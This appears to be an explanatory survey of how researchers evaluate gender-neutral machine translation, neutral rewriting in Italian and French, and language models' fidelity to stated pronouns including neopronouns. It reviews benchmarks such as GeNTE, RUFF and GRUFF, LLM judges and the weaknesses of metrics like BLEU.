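Three professional translators neutralised the Italian for "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". One replaced the masculine *i pensionati* with *le persone pensionate* ("pensioned people"), another with *chi percepisce una pensione* ("those who receive a pension"), and the third with *le persone in pensione* ("people in retirement"). All three versions are correct, but a word list made from any one of them would count the other two as misses.

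Translators normally neutralise the same sentence in different ways. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025), three translators separately neutralised sets of 200 sentences. All three chose identical wording in 9.3% of cases for German, 11% for Spanish, about 13.5% for Italian and 14.9% for Greek. Word lists fail to score some translations even when these only have to be masculine or feminine. In *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024), at least 20% of the samples in each benchmark got no score because the listed words didn't appear.

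Evaluators therefore grade translations for neutrality sentence by sentence. They usually count a translation as neutral only if no mention of a person in it shows gender.

### GeNTE and the general translation metrics

Piergentili and colleagues introduced the first benchmark of this kind, GeNTE, in *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* (2023). It has 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament, with Italian translations. Half of the sentences leave everyone's gender open and should be translated neutrally. The other half state a gender with words such as "Mrs" or "him" and should get a gendered translation, so a model that neutralises everything fails half the test. The researchers edited any sentence that mentioned both people whose gender was stated and people whose gender was left open, so GeNTE doesn't test whether a model can use gendered language for one person and neutral language for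 another in the same sentence.

Each English sentence comes with a gendered and a neutral Italian reference translation. In principle, an evaluator could compare a model's output with both and see which one it resembles more. Piergentili and colleagues tried this with seven general metrics, on translations by DeepL and Amazon Translate. Both systems had translated nearly all the ambiguous sentences with gendered forms, so the researchers edited neutral wording into the output to have something to test. These are the scores for the edited DeepL translations:

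| Metric | Compared with the neutral reference | Compared with the gendered reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 24.86 | 23.78 |
| chrF | 55.47 | 56.03 |
| COMET | 84.97 | 85.26 |
| BLEURT | 76.33 | 76.58 |

All of these translations were neutral, so the scores in the middle column should be clearly higher. With BLEU, they are higher by about one point. With the other three metrics, including the neural metrics COMET and BLEURT, they are slightly lower. BLEU isn't reliable for single sentences either. It matched only 52% of the neutral DeepL translations to the neutral reference, which is close to chance.

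Neural metrics compare meanings, and *i cittadini* ("the citizens") means nearly the same as *la cittadinanza* ("the citizenry"). Piergentili and colleagues add that neutral expressions are probably rare in the metrics' training data, so the metrics treat them as less likely. Savoldi and colleagues cite Zaranis and colleagues (2025) as evidence that metrics such as COMET can favour masculine forms. A team that uses COMET scores to choose between two versions of its system might therefore pick the one that uses more masculine forms.

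*FairTranslate* scores inclusive French with BLEU and COMET. It covers 62 occupations, and every French sentence has a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive version. The inclusive version joins the endings with a full stop, as in *Un.e ingénieur.e*. For ambiguous sentences, such as one that begins "An engineer works at an industrial site", the English is the same in all three cases. A model that always gives the same translation can match only one of the three references, so the scores for these sentences mainly show which form the model uses by default. Other sentences contain a cue, such as "This dietitian is known for" meeting the needs of "*their* patients". The expected French there is *Ce.tte diététicien.ne*, and a good neutral paraphrase would lose points.

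Part of the gap between inclusive and gendered French may therefore come from the metrics. Regardless of the metrics, the four models almost never wrote *iel*, a French neopronoun that combines *il* ("he") and *elle* ("she"), even when the prompt was tailored to inclusive language. The new French forms may not be the only difficulty, because a model can also mistake the English singular *they* for a plural.

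### From a classifier to an LLM judge

As an alternative to the general metrics, Piergentili and colleagues trained a classifier, a small language model that labels an Italian sentence as gendered or neutral. They had no large collection of neutral Italian to train it on, so they wrote 800 sets of expressions, such as *il vicinato*, *i vicini* and *le vicine* for "the neighbours", and used GPT-3.5 to turn them into 380,000 sentences. The classifier labelled 90% of the DeepL test translations and 87% of the Amazon ones correctly, compared with 78% of each for the best general metric.

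The classifier works only for Italian, and its only input is the translation, so it would accept a neutral sentence even if it were unrelated to the English source. Frenda and colleagues used it to score neutral rewriting and translation in the CALAMITA challenge, so those scores don't show whether the outputs kept the original meaning.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. It can read the English as well, and it doesn't need new training data for each language. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*, tried five models as judges with four prompts. The most detailed prompt gives eight worked examples and takes the judge through these steps:

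1. Find every phrase in the translation that refers to people, including adjectives and verbs.
2. Label each phrase masculine, feminine or neutral. Only the gender that it conveys about the person counts, so *la cittadinanza* is neutral although the noun is grammatically feminine.
3. Check each phrase against the English. A masculine phrase is correct only if the English has a masculine cue such as "he" or "Mr", and a feminine phrase needs a feminine cue. Neutral phrases are always correct. Names don't count as cues.
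4. Label the whole translation "neutral" if all its phrases are neutral, "correctly gendered" if its gendered phrases match cues in the English, and "wrongly gendered" if they don't.

One test sentence is about citizens who might feel swindled or sacrificed to economic interests. In the Spanish translation, GPT-4o marked *los ciudadanos* ("the citizens") and *se sientan estafados* ("feel swindled") as masculine and wrong, and *víctimas sacrificadas* ("sacrificed victims") as neutral and correct. It labelled the translation as a whole "wrongly gendered".

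The other three prompts leave out the English, the list of phrases or both. Here is how often GPT-4o correctly labelled professional Italian translations as gendered or neutral. The table counts "correctly gendered" and "wrongly gendered" both as gendered:

| What the judge received and produced | Gendered translations | Neutral translations | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italian only; verdict | 79.36% | 71.12% | 75.24% |
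| Italian only; phrases, then verdict | 94.30% | 74.20% | 84.25% |
| English and Italian; verdict | 94.03% | 11.19% | 52.61% |
| English and Italian; phrases, then verdict | 94.77% | 86.66% | 90.72% |
| The 2023 classifier, for comparison | 84.79% | 77.95% | 81.37% |

Without the list of phrases, GPT-4o labeled nearly everything as gendered when it was also given the English. With the list, it did better than the classifier. The same prompt reached 92% in German and 95% in Spanish.

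These figures are probably too optimistic for real output, because a model may neutralise one word and miss the next, while a professional's neutral translation is neutral throughout. Piergentili and colleagues also tested the judges on 1,080 Italian translations that GPT-4 had produced for an earlier study, *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024). Human experts had found 740 of them fully neutral. With the most detailed prompt, GPT-4o recognised 95% of the 740, but only 80% of the translations it labelled neutral were fully neutral. Those percentages imply that it accepted 175 of the 340 translations that were wholly or partly gendered. The classifier accepted 181, so GPT-4o's main advantage over the classifier is that it works in other languages.

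The judge was also less accurate when it had to decide whether a gendered phrase was justified, at 77% in Italian, 81% in Spanish and 84% in German. In Italian, it caught only 52% of the unjustified gendered translations and labelled most of the rest "correctly gendered". Masculine generics in the English source sentences may explain some of these errors. GeNTE classes a sentence about "an accused employer" who must prove "his innocence" as ambiguous, but under the judge's rules "his" is a masculine cue.

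### Recognising that neutrality is needed, and producing it

Savoldi and colleagues extended GeNTE to Spanish, German and Greek. The extended dataset, mGeNTE, has 1,500 sentences for each of four language pairs, again split evenly between ambiguous sentences and sentences that state a gender. They used it to test five downloadable open-weight models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi 4 14B. The number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

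For each sentence, the model first had to label the English as gendered or neutral and then translate it. This separates recognising that a sentence calls for neutral wording from writing it. The prompt always contained the task rules and four worked examples. Savoldi and colleagues varied two other parts: an opening instruction that described the model as a translator specialised in gender-neutral language, and guidelines such as using collective nouns and avoiding masculine generics. They tested prompts with both parts, each part alone and neither, which gave four set-ups and 80 combinations of model, language and prompt.

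GPT-4o graded the translations with the four-step prompt, and its verdicts counted simply as gendered or neutral. To check it, native speakers labelled 1,000 outputs by hand:

| Language | Accuracy of the judge | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 96% | 0.94 |
| Italian | 92% | 0.87 |
| German | 89% | 0.85 |
| Greek | 89% | 0.80 |
| All | 92% | 0.87 |

F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for gendered outputs and the F1 for neutral ones, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. Macro F1 is the more informative column here because half of the checked outputs came from sentences that state a gender, and most of those translations are plainly gendered and easy to grade. A two-way label also can't distinguish a masculine translation of "Madam President"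 from a feminine one.

The models were good at labelling the English. These are their macro F1 scores, averaged over the four prompt set-ups:

| Model | German | Greek | Spanish | Italian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | – | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 14B | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

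Their translations were less reliable. When the English stated a gender, the models consistently and correctly wrote gendered translations. When it was ambiguous, they often did the same, even right after labelling the sentence "neutral". For ambiguous sentences, the label and the translation often agreed in fewer than half of cases, which is worse than chance. Agreement was higher only for Qwen in Spanish and German and for Phi in German.

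The model that was best at labelling did not produce the most neutral translations. Qwen produced the most overall, followed by Llama 3.3 70B in Spanish and Italian and by Phi in German and Greek. Greek and Italian had the lowest rates of neutral translation. Greek also had the poorest general translation quality, scoring 0.83 on a neural metric where the other languages scored 0.95 or 0.96. The low rate in Italian is harder to explain.

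Savoldi and colleagues suggest that German did well because inclusive wording is more widespread in German. The strict scoring rule may also have helped. The German references for ambiguous sentences contain about 1.8 gendered words each, compared with 2.3 in Greek and 2.6 in Spanish, so a German translation has fewer chances to fail. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Spanish did better than Greek despite having more gendered words.

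The prompt strongly affected how many neutral translations the models wrote. They wrote the most when it included both the opening instruction and the guidelines, and the fewest when it included neither. Larger models gained more from the extra text. Without it, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models, while Qwen still did fairly well. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) found a similar effect in Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch, where systems mostly defaulted to masculine forms but gave more varied and neutral translations when prompted for alternatives.

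Newer models may have narrowed the gap between labelling and translating. But when *ConGA* (2026) tested two systems on translation from English into Italian, both still chose masculine forms far more often than feminine ones for people whose gender was ambiguous.

### Which parts of the prompt the model used

To find out why the labels and translations diverged, Savoldi and colleagues analysed Qwen with the full prompt. They used an attribution method, which estimates how much each token of the input contributed to the output. A model represents every input token *i* as a list of numbers, *eᵢ*. It also computes a raw score for each token it might write. If *L* is the sum of these scores over the label or over the whole translation, the contribution of input token *i* is

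*s(i)* = | *eᵢ* · ∇*L* |

where ∇*L* shows how *L* would change if the numbers in *eᵢ* changed slightly. The researchers then looked at which parts of the prompt the ten highest-scoring tokens came from.

Qwen's choice of label depended mostly on the task rules and hardly on the English sentence, except when the sentence contained a word like *he* or *her*. Qwen seems to have answered "gendered" when it found such a word and "neutral" when it didn't. That works well on mGeNTE because the researchers picked the sentences partly by searching for those words. So the high label scores don't show that a model would notice a less obvious clue, such as one that appears two sentences earlier.

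When translating, the model relied more on the guidelines and on the neutral translations in the worked examples, which fits the finding that richer prompts helped. The label "neutral" contributed about equally to neutral and gendered translations, so writing the label first doesn't seem to have made the model more likely to translate neutrally.

The analysis covers one model, and it spreads the contributions over the whole translation even though only a few words carry gender. The formula also uses an absolute value, so it shows how strongly a token affected the output but not whether it made neutral wording more or less likely.

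### Scores for rewriting

In rewriting, most of the input should stay the same. Researchers use several scores to compare the result with a reference rewrite:

- *Precision and recall*, applied to the changes that the model makes, require a list of acceptable changes, which is hard to write for neutralisation. F1 has the same limitation.
- *Word error rate* is the number of words that someone would have to replace, delete or insert to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. Lower is better. It treats a valid synonym as an error.
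- *BLEU* takes the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root and lowers the result if the output is too short.
- *chrF* compares short sequences of characters and combines precision and recall. It gives partial credit for similar spellings, so "chairman" does fairly well against "chair".

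Suppose that the input is "The committee will publish the full report in March and the chairman will answer questions from the press", and that the reference changes only "chairman" to "chair". A model that returns the input untouched has failed completely. But 17 of its 18 words are in the reference, as are 15 of its 17 two-word sequences, 13 of 16 three-word sequences and 11 of 15 four-word sequences. This gives

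BLEU = (17/18 × 15/17 × 13/16 × 11/15)^(1/4) = 0.839

or 83.9 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. A better model might write "the person chairing it", which is neutral and means the same:

| Output | Neutral? | BLEU | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| … the chair will answer … | Yes | 100 | 0% |
| … the chairman will answer … | No | 83.9 | 5.6% |
| … the person chairing it will answer … | Yes | 74.8 | 16.7% |

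The unchanged input scores better than a correct rewrite on both measures. A BLEU score for rewriting therefore means little unless the unchanged input's score appears next to it.

### GeNRe and the score of an unchanged sentence

Doyen and Todirascu (2025) do report that baseline in *GeNRe*. Their system neutralises French by replacing masculine plurals with collective nouns, whose gender doesn't depend on who is in the group. *Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal* ("avid readers fund the newspaper") becomes *Le lectorat assidu finance le journal* ("the avid readership funds the newspaper"). The adjective and verb have to change along with the noun.

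They compiled a dictionary of 315 collective nouns and wrote rules to replace the nouns and adjust the words around them. They also trained two small language models, T5 and M2M100, on the output of the rules. Finally, they tested Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, with three different instructions. The test used 250 sentences from Wikipedia and 250 from the European Parliament, all neutralised by hand:

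| System | Word error rate, Wikipedia | Word error rate, Parliament | BLEU, Wikipedia | BLEU, Parliament |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged input | 12.6% | 12.4% | 80.7 | 82.9 |
| Rules | 4.0% | 3.8% | 92.1 | 93.7 |
| T5 | 6.7% | 4.3% | 87.4 | 93.1 |
| M2M100 | 6.6% | 4.2% | 88.2 | 93.2 |
| Claude, basic instruction | 13.9% | 10.7% | 80.2 | 85.3 |
| Claude, given the collective noun | 4.7% | 4.2% | 92.8 | 94.2 |
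| Claude, correcting the rules' output | 11.3% | 9.0% | 85.0 | 85.3 |

With the basic instruction, Claude scored about the same as doing nothing. It could get this score even if it changed the text, since a neutral noun other than the expected one also counts against it. But it also made real mistakes, such as changing a debt "to the merchants" (*aux marchands*) to one "to the trade" (*au négoce*). Doyen and Todirascu used GPT-4o mini to label Claude's errors and counted 238 errors of meaning with this instruction.

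Claude did as well as the rules when it was given the right noun. But the researchers chose the test sentences by searching for nouns listed in their dictionary, so any system with access to the dictionary already had most of the answer. The results show how well these systems fit a known noun into a sentence, but are much weaker evidence of whether they could find a suitable one.

Claude's attempts to correct the rules' output mostly moved it further from the reference. In one case, Claude turned *la rébellion cachée* ("the hidden rebellion") back into the masculine *les rebelles cachés* ("the hidden rebels"). The output did need some correction, though, because the rules often left verbs or adjectives in the wrong form. They also produced a sentence in which the Nigerian army both destroyed an armoured vehicle and regretted its loss.

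A program has to find the words that agree with a noun before it can change them. Precision and recall work well for scoring this step because each noun has a definite list of words that agree with it. On the Wikipedia sentences, a standard grammar-analysis tool found 72% of these words (recall), but only about 10% of the words it picked were right (precision). Doyen and Todirascu's rules raised recall to 86% and precision to 77%.

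Doyen and Todirascu also measured cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the meaning of two sentences. On average, the unchanged input scored 97.2 out of 100 and the rules' output scored 99.1. Neutralising a sentence should leave its meaning nearly the same, so this score can't show whether a model has neutralised it. They used it only to check that the meaning was preserved.

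### Scoring neutrality and meaning separately

Rewriting in English is easier because singular *they* is available and few words have to agree with it. *NeuTral Rewriter* (2021) describes a set of English rules and a neural model that was trained on the rules' output and outperformed them. In *GeNRe*, the trained models did slightly worse than the rules.

Large language models make other kinds of mistakes. *GATE X-E* (2024) found that most of GPT-3.5's errors in neutral rewriting were either unrelated changes to the text or replies that no rewriting was necessary. A neutrality classifier would catch a sentence wrongly left unchanged, but it would accept an unrelated change that happened to be neutral. A score for preserved meaning could catch the unrelated change, but it can't replace the classifier because it would give the unchanged sentence a perfect score.

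Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian*, therefore scored both neutrality and faithfulness to the input. They prompted several language models with a few examples and trained some of them further on rewriting data. Open-weight models that were only prompted did better than the one existing system built for neutral rewriting in Italian. The further-trained models matched or beat the best of these prompted models, although they were much smaller.

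Piergentili and colleagues also found that choosing training data for neutrality can conflict with choosing it to preserve meaning. For instance, replacing *i pensionati* with *la popolazione* ("the population") would remove the masculine form, but the sentence would no longer be about pensioners.

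## Scoring pronouns for a person whose pronouns are known

Pronouns are easier to score than neutral rewriting once a text says which ones a person uses, because only one set is then correct. Researchers call a model's ability to keep using that set pronoun fidelity. (Pronouns that a model introduces when nobody has given any need a different kind of test.)

The model has to pick the right form as well as the right set. English pronouns have five forms:

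| Form | With *they* | With *xe* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | They arrived. | Xe arrived. |
| Object | I saw them. | I saw xem. |
| Before a noun | That is their book. | That is xyr book. |
| Standing alone | The book is theirs. | The book is xyrs. |
| Reflexive | They taught themself. | Xe taught xemself. |

### Three tests

In the simplest test, a model fills in a blank. Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023), in *MISGENDERED*, first state a person's pronouns, such as "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself," and then give a sentence with a gap, such as "Aamari needs your history book. Could you lend it to ___?" The correct answer is *xem*, but GPT-J, one of the models tested, chose *her*. The test combines 50 sentence templates with 500 American first names and eleven pronoun sets (*he*, *she*, *they* and eight neopronouns).

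A program fills the gap with the matching form from each of the eleven pronoun sets and takes the version to which the model assigns the highest probability as the model's answer. The model doesn't write any text in this test. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

Free text is closer to how people use these systems. *I'm fully who I am* (Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues, 2023) introduced TANGO, a set of 2,880 opening sentences adapted from the Nonbinary Wiki. One is "Casey is an American actor and they are known for their roles in film". The model continues the text, and a program checks whether the first pronoun in the continuation matches the one in the opening.

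That rule is crude. If the continuation began "Casey has a sister, and she is also an actor", the program would count *she* as misgendering Casey. Ovalle and colleagues tried software that works out whom each pronoun refers to, but it often failed on *they* and neopronouns. They also had three people label each of 1,200 continuations, and the simple rule agreed with the majority in 85 to 95% of cases, depending on the model. The human labels weren't fully reliable either. In a trial round, annotators got 45% of the neopronoun cases wrong, and a short lesson reduced this to 17%.

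MISGENDERED and TANGO mention only one person. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, built a test called RUFF that adds a second. An item has three parts:

- *Introduction*: "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full."
- *Distractor*, about someone else: "The taxpayer needed coffee because their day had started very early."
- *Gap*: "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns."

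Only *her* is correct. An item has zero to five distractor sentences, all about the same second person. A program fills the gap with *his*, *her*, *their* and *xyr* in turn and compares the probabilities of the whole text, so guessing would get 25%. The most probable version counts as the model's answer, whatever the margin. In an example without a distractor, one model's log probability was −102.96 with *her* and −103.41 with *their*. This counts as fully correct, although *her* was only about 1.6 times as probable.

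Two people who filled in 600 RUFF items each got 99.8% of them right. A program that always copied the first pronoun in the text would get 100%, because the introduction always comes first. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps track of people, but a low score clearly shows a problem.

### Four kinds of failure

Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike, but there are at least four ways to go wrong. The tests differ in which ones they can detect:

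| Failure | Example | Choice between listed pronouns | First pronoun in free text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong pronoun | Casey uses *xe*: "Casey lost his keys." | Detected | Detected |
| No pronoun | Casey uses *xe*: "Casey lost the keys." | Can't occur | Nothing to compare |
| Wrong case form | Casey uses *xe*: "We gave xe the keys." | Can't occur | Missed unless the program checks the form |
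| Singular *they* read as plural | Casey uses *they*: "They met at drama school and later married." | Doesn't show | Counted as correct |

The listed options always include a pronoun and all have the right form, which rules out the second and third failures. This is one reason a model's blank-filling and free-text scores can differ.

Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write out their answers and then labelled a sample by hand. If *her* belongs in the gap before "grading policy", then "his grading policy" has the wrong pronoun, "hers grading policy" has the wrong form, and "the grading policy" has no pronoun. Some models offered two pronouns or declined to answer.

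Avoiding pronouns doesn't misgender anyone. But if a model avoids them only for people who use neopronouns, those people get stiffer and more repetitive text than everyone else. An evaluator should therefore count outputs that avoid pronouns separately for each pronoun set.

The plural reading is the hardest failure to detect, because *they* is correct for both one person and several. In the table's example, only "met" and "married" suggest that the model is treating Casey as a couple. None of the three tests measures this failure.

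### Results with one person

Hossain and colleagues tested 19 models from seven families, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The average zero-shot accuracy was 75.9% for *he* and *she*. In the published version, it was 31.0% for *they* and 7.6% for neopronouns. A revised version gives 34.2% and 7.7%, and the more detailed results below come from it. The neopronoun score is lower than chance, so the models were biased toward other pronouns over the ones they had just been given.

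Even the score for *he* and *she* depends partly on whether the person's name happens to match the pronoun, because the models often followed the name instead of the declaration. When a person declared *he*, the models were right 92.1% of the time if the name was typically male and 34.7% if it was typically female.

Scores on *they* varied widely between models. In Meta's OPT family, they rose from 21.2% for a small version to 94.2% for the largest one tested. Adding examples to the prompt improved scores on neopronouns but could lower scores on *they*. With 20 examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 16.5% to 64.7% on neopronouns and fell from 92.5% to 80.7% on *they*.

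TANGO found the same ranking of pronouns. GPT-2 kept *he* and *she* in 82% of its continuations, *they* in 46% and neopronouns in 10%, according to the human labels. The early-2023 version of ChatGPT did much better, with 96%, 95% and 74% respectively on the automatic score. The older models also didn't always seem to treat neopronouns as pronouns. When *fae* appeared as a subject, it had "the" or "a" before it 43% of the time, as if the text were about fairies. ChatGPT almost never made this mistake.

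Three older models were more likely to keep using *they* for someone described by a phrase like "the cellist in my orchestra" than for someone referred to by name. Human readers similarly accept singular *they* more readily for people they don't know. Non-binary people are therefore more likely to be misgendered in texts that use their names.

Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, repeated the blank-filling test on five newer models in July 2025. These are the accuracies in per cent. The last two columns average the paper's separate figures for eight neopronouns:

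| Model | *he* | *she* | *they* | Neopronouns, zero-shot | Neopronouns, few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 96.8 | 97.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 94.3 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 88.8 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 30.7 | 89.1 |

The two best models no longer follow the old ranking. Claude was right every time with *xe* but only 90.2% of the time with *he*. Both models are now old, so this test probably no longer separates the leading systems.

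DeepSeek probably failed to use the expected answer format in the zero-shot test, since a few examples were enough to raise its score on *he* from 21% to 77.9%. Tang and colleagues suggest instead that it had less English training data and little exposure to non-binary pronouns, but that is hard to believe because its zero-shot score on *xe* was more than twice its score on *he*.

The models also had to supply the correct form of the pronoun themselves. Qwen-Turbo was right 91.2% of the time on subject forms, but only 52.0% on reflexives and 34.2% on possessives that stand alone, such as *xyrs*. Many of its errors may therefore be the wrong case of the right pronoun, which the published scores don't separate from wrong pronouns.

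Tang and colleagues also added a task in the opposite direction, in which the model reads a sentence pair such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and classifies Alex as male, female or non-binary. The 19,800 items deliberately include names that don't fit the pronoun. GPT-4o got 99.2% right overall, DeepSeek-V3 95.1%, Claude 91.4%, Qwen2.5 88.9% and Qwen-Turbo 85.3%. Claude was weak on items that paired *he* with a female name, answering "male" only 41.7% of the time.

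This task has a questionable answer key. Hossain and colleagues point out that pronouns don't reveal a person's gender identity, and that someone who uses *xe* may well be a man or a woman. A model that answers "non-binary" for every *xe* gets full marks for an assumption it arguably shouldn't make, so a high score isn't clearly good. The results do still show whether a name can override a pronoun.

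### Results with a second person

RUFF's original results cover 37 models, up to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Without a distractor, all beat random guessing, and the best reached 95% accuracy. They were most accurate with *he*, then *she*, and least accurate with *they* and *xe*.

A single distractor sentence lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. A drop of that size would take a model from 90% to 56%. The accountant is named again right before the gap, so it is still clear whom the pronoun refers to.

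Adding more distractors affected the two main types of model differently. Decoder-only models, the type behind today's chatbots, read text from left to right, and they got steadily worse. Llama 2 70B fell to 37% with five distractors. Encoder-only models, which people mostly use for tasks such as classification, read the text on both sides of a gap. They did worst with one distractor and partly recovered with more. One of them, MosaicBERT, still got 87% with five distractors although it is about 500 times smaller than Llama 2 70B, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

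Gautam and colleagues then looked at which wrong pronoun the models chose. They called the error distraction if the pronoun belonged to the taxpayer, and bias if the model preferred that pronoun for the same sentence with no context. They left out cases where the taxpayer's pronoun was also the one the model preferred. Distraction and bias accounted for 74 to 93% of the remaining errors. In decoder-only models, the share due to distraction grew with every added sentence and levelled off just below 85%.

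Gautam compared six models with versions that the company DeepSeek had trained further in step-by-step reasoning, using worked solutions mostly in mathematics, coding and logic. Accuracy rose by 31% in relative terms across six tests, including MISGENDERED and RUFF with and without a distractor. Most of the models still scored only slightly above random guessing on the tests where Gautam could calculate a baseline.

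Part of the gain also came from better instruction-following. Five of the six original models hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, already had been, and the extra training made it worse on MISGENDERED and on RUFF without a distractor.

There is little evidence here about the strongest commercial models. In 2024, Gautam and colleagues avoided closed systems to keep their test items out of training data. GPT-4o's near-perfect results come from texts about one person and may not hold for texts about two.

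### The same test in German

German should make the task easier, because nouns and articles show a person's gender too. Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026), in *GRUFF*, tested this with four combinations:

| Noun ("the vet") | Subject pronoun |
| --- | --- |
| *der Tierarzt* (masculine) | *er* |
| *die Tierärztin* (feminine) | *sie* |
| *dier Tierarzt\*in* (gender star) | *xier* |
| *de Tierarzte* (a newly devised neutral system) | *en* |

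One gap sentence is "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet" ("The vet said that ___ doesn't work weekends"). The feminine noun alone points to *sie*. Without an introduction stating the person's pronouns, the seven models, which included Llama 3.3 70B, almost always chose the *er* or *sie* that matched the noun. They almost never chose a neopronoun on their own, even after a noun with a gender star, but they could repeat one from an introduction.

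Distractors still lowered accuracy sharply for all four sets. The models often copied the other person's pronoun, even though the noun in the gap sentence was enough to give the answer *sie*. This copying accounted for 72% of Llama's errors with one distractor and 84% with five.

Averaged over items with an introduction, accuracy was 66.5% for *er*, 63.2% for *sie*, 66.7% for *xier* and 23.5% for *en*. The first three don't differ significantly, so the German results don't show the gap between masculine and feminine pronouns that RUFF found in English. Mewes and colleagues think the repeated gender marking on nouns explains this. Results for *xier* varied far more than those for *er* or *sie*, so its average is less reassuring.

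Some non-binary German speakers use *dey*, and others want no pronoun at all. For the second group, avoiding pronouns is correct, but GRUFF always requires the model to choose one.

### Rare pronouns in fragments

One explanation for the trouble with neopronouns is that they are rare in training data. Hossain and colleagues searched C4, a large collection of web text, and found *he* in about 553 million documents and *xe* in 2.5 million. The search also overstates neopronoun use because it matches strings of letters regardless of meaning. For example, a top result for the neopronoun *co* was a list of towns in Colorado, abbreviated "CO". *They* appeared in 769 million documents, more than *he*, but the top results used it as a plural. A model's training data can therefore contain many examples of *they* but few of its singular use.

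*Tokenization Matters* (2023) examines a related cause, how software splits words into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with small pieces of text and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words such as *her* end up as one token, while rare words may stay split, so *xem* might remain *x* + *em*. Fertility, the number of tokens per word, is close to 1 when the software keeps words whole.

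A pronoun split into several tokens is harder to learn because each piece also occurs in unrelated words, and the model sees few examples of the pieces forming a pronoun. But fragmentation can't be the whole explanation. *Xe* is often two tokens, yet when only one person was mentioned, the larger decoder-only models in RUFF reused it more reliably than *they*, with Llama 2 13B reaching 96%. Fragmentation also can't explain why a distractor disrupts *he* and *she*, which are single tokens.

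Fragments also affect the scoring. Since token probabilities multiply, their logarithms add up, and an extra token always lowers the total. Mewes and colleagues therefore used the average per token, but this can favour the longer option. Suppose that the other 19 tokens of a sentence have a total log probability of −50, that *her* adds −1.6, and that *xem* adds −2.3 for its first piece and −0.1 for its second:

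| Option | Tokens | Sum | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *her* | 20 | −51.6 | −2.58 |
| *xem* | 21 | −52.4 | −2.50 |

Summing favours *her* and averaging favours *xem*, even though both use the same model probabilities. If *xier* is split into more pieces than *en*, averaging may have contributed to the gap between them in GRUFF. Averaging alone can't have decided the result, because the models almost never chose *xier* when the text hadn't introduced it.

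### Copying the nearest pronoun

The RUFF errors suggest that models copy a nearby pronoun instead of tracking the person, but outputs alone can't prove it. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked inside ten chatbot-style models for the cause. Their examples separate three influences. In one text, a technician uses *they*, a customer mentioned afterwards uses *she*, and the stereotype for technicians is *he*:

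| Influence | Predicted pronoun for the technician |
| --- | --- |
| Binding: the pronoun that the text gave the technician | *they* |
| Recency: the last pronoun mentioned | *she* |
| Stereotype: the pronoun that people associate with the job | *he* |

A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Trinley and colleagues ran a model on two different texts and copied part of these numbers from one run into the other. If the answer then changed as recency predicts, for example, the copied part carried information about recency. They searched for the best layer and the best part to copy for each influence. In the six smaller models where they ran the full search, copying the best part had the predicted effect in 60 to 100% of cases, so all three influences were present. Binding and stereotype largely overlapped inside the models, while recency was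 more distinct.

To estimate how much each influence matters, the researchers fitted a simple formula to the models' answers after such swaps. The score of a candidate pronoun *a* is

score(*a*) = *w*_B · [*a* = binding pronoun] + *w*_R · [*a* = recent pronoun] + *w*_S · [*a* = stereotyped pronoun]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and each weight *w* is the strength of one influence. The weights for recency and stereotype can differ between *he*, *she* and *they*. The formula's predictions closely matched the actual probabilities, with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 means identical.

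The paper describes this as explaining 91 to 99.5% of the models' behaviour, which is too strong. The number measures how similar two sets of probabilities are, not how many answers the formula predicts correctly, and a formula with binding alone already reached 0.70 to 0.98. Comparing versions of the formula is more informative. Removing binding lowered the similarity by at most 0.024 and raised it in some models, while removing both recency and stereotype usually lowered it the most. So the models seem to have relied mainly on those two shortcuts and only a little on the link between the person and the pronoun.

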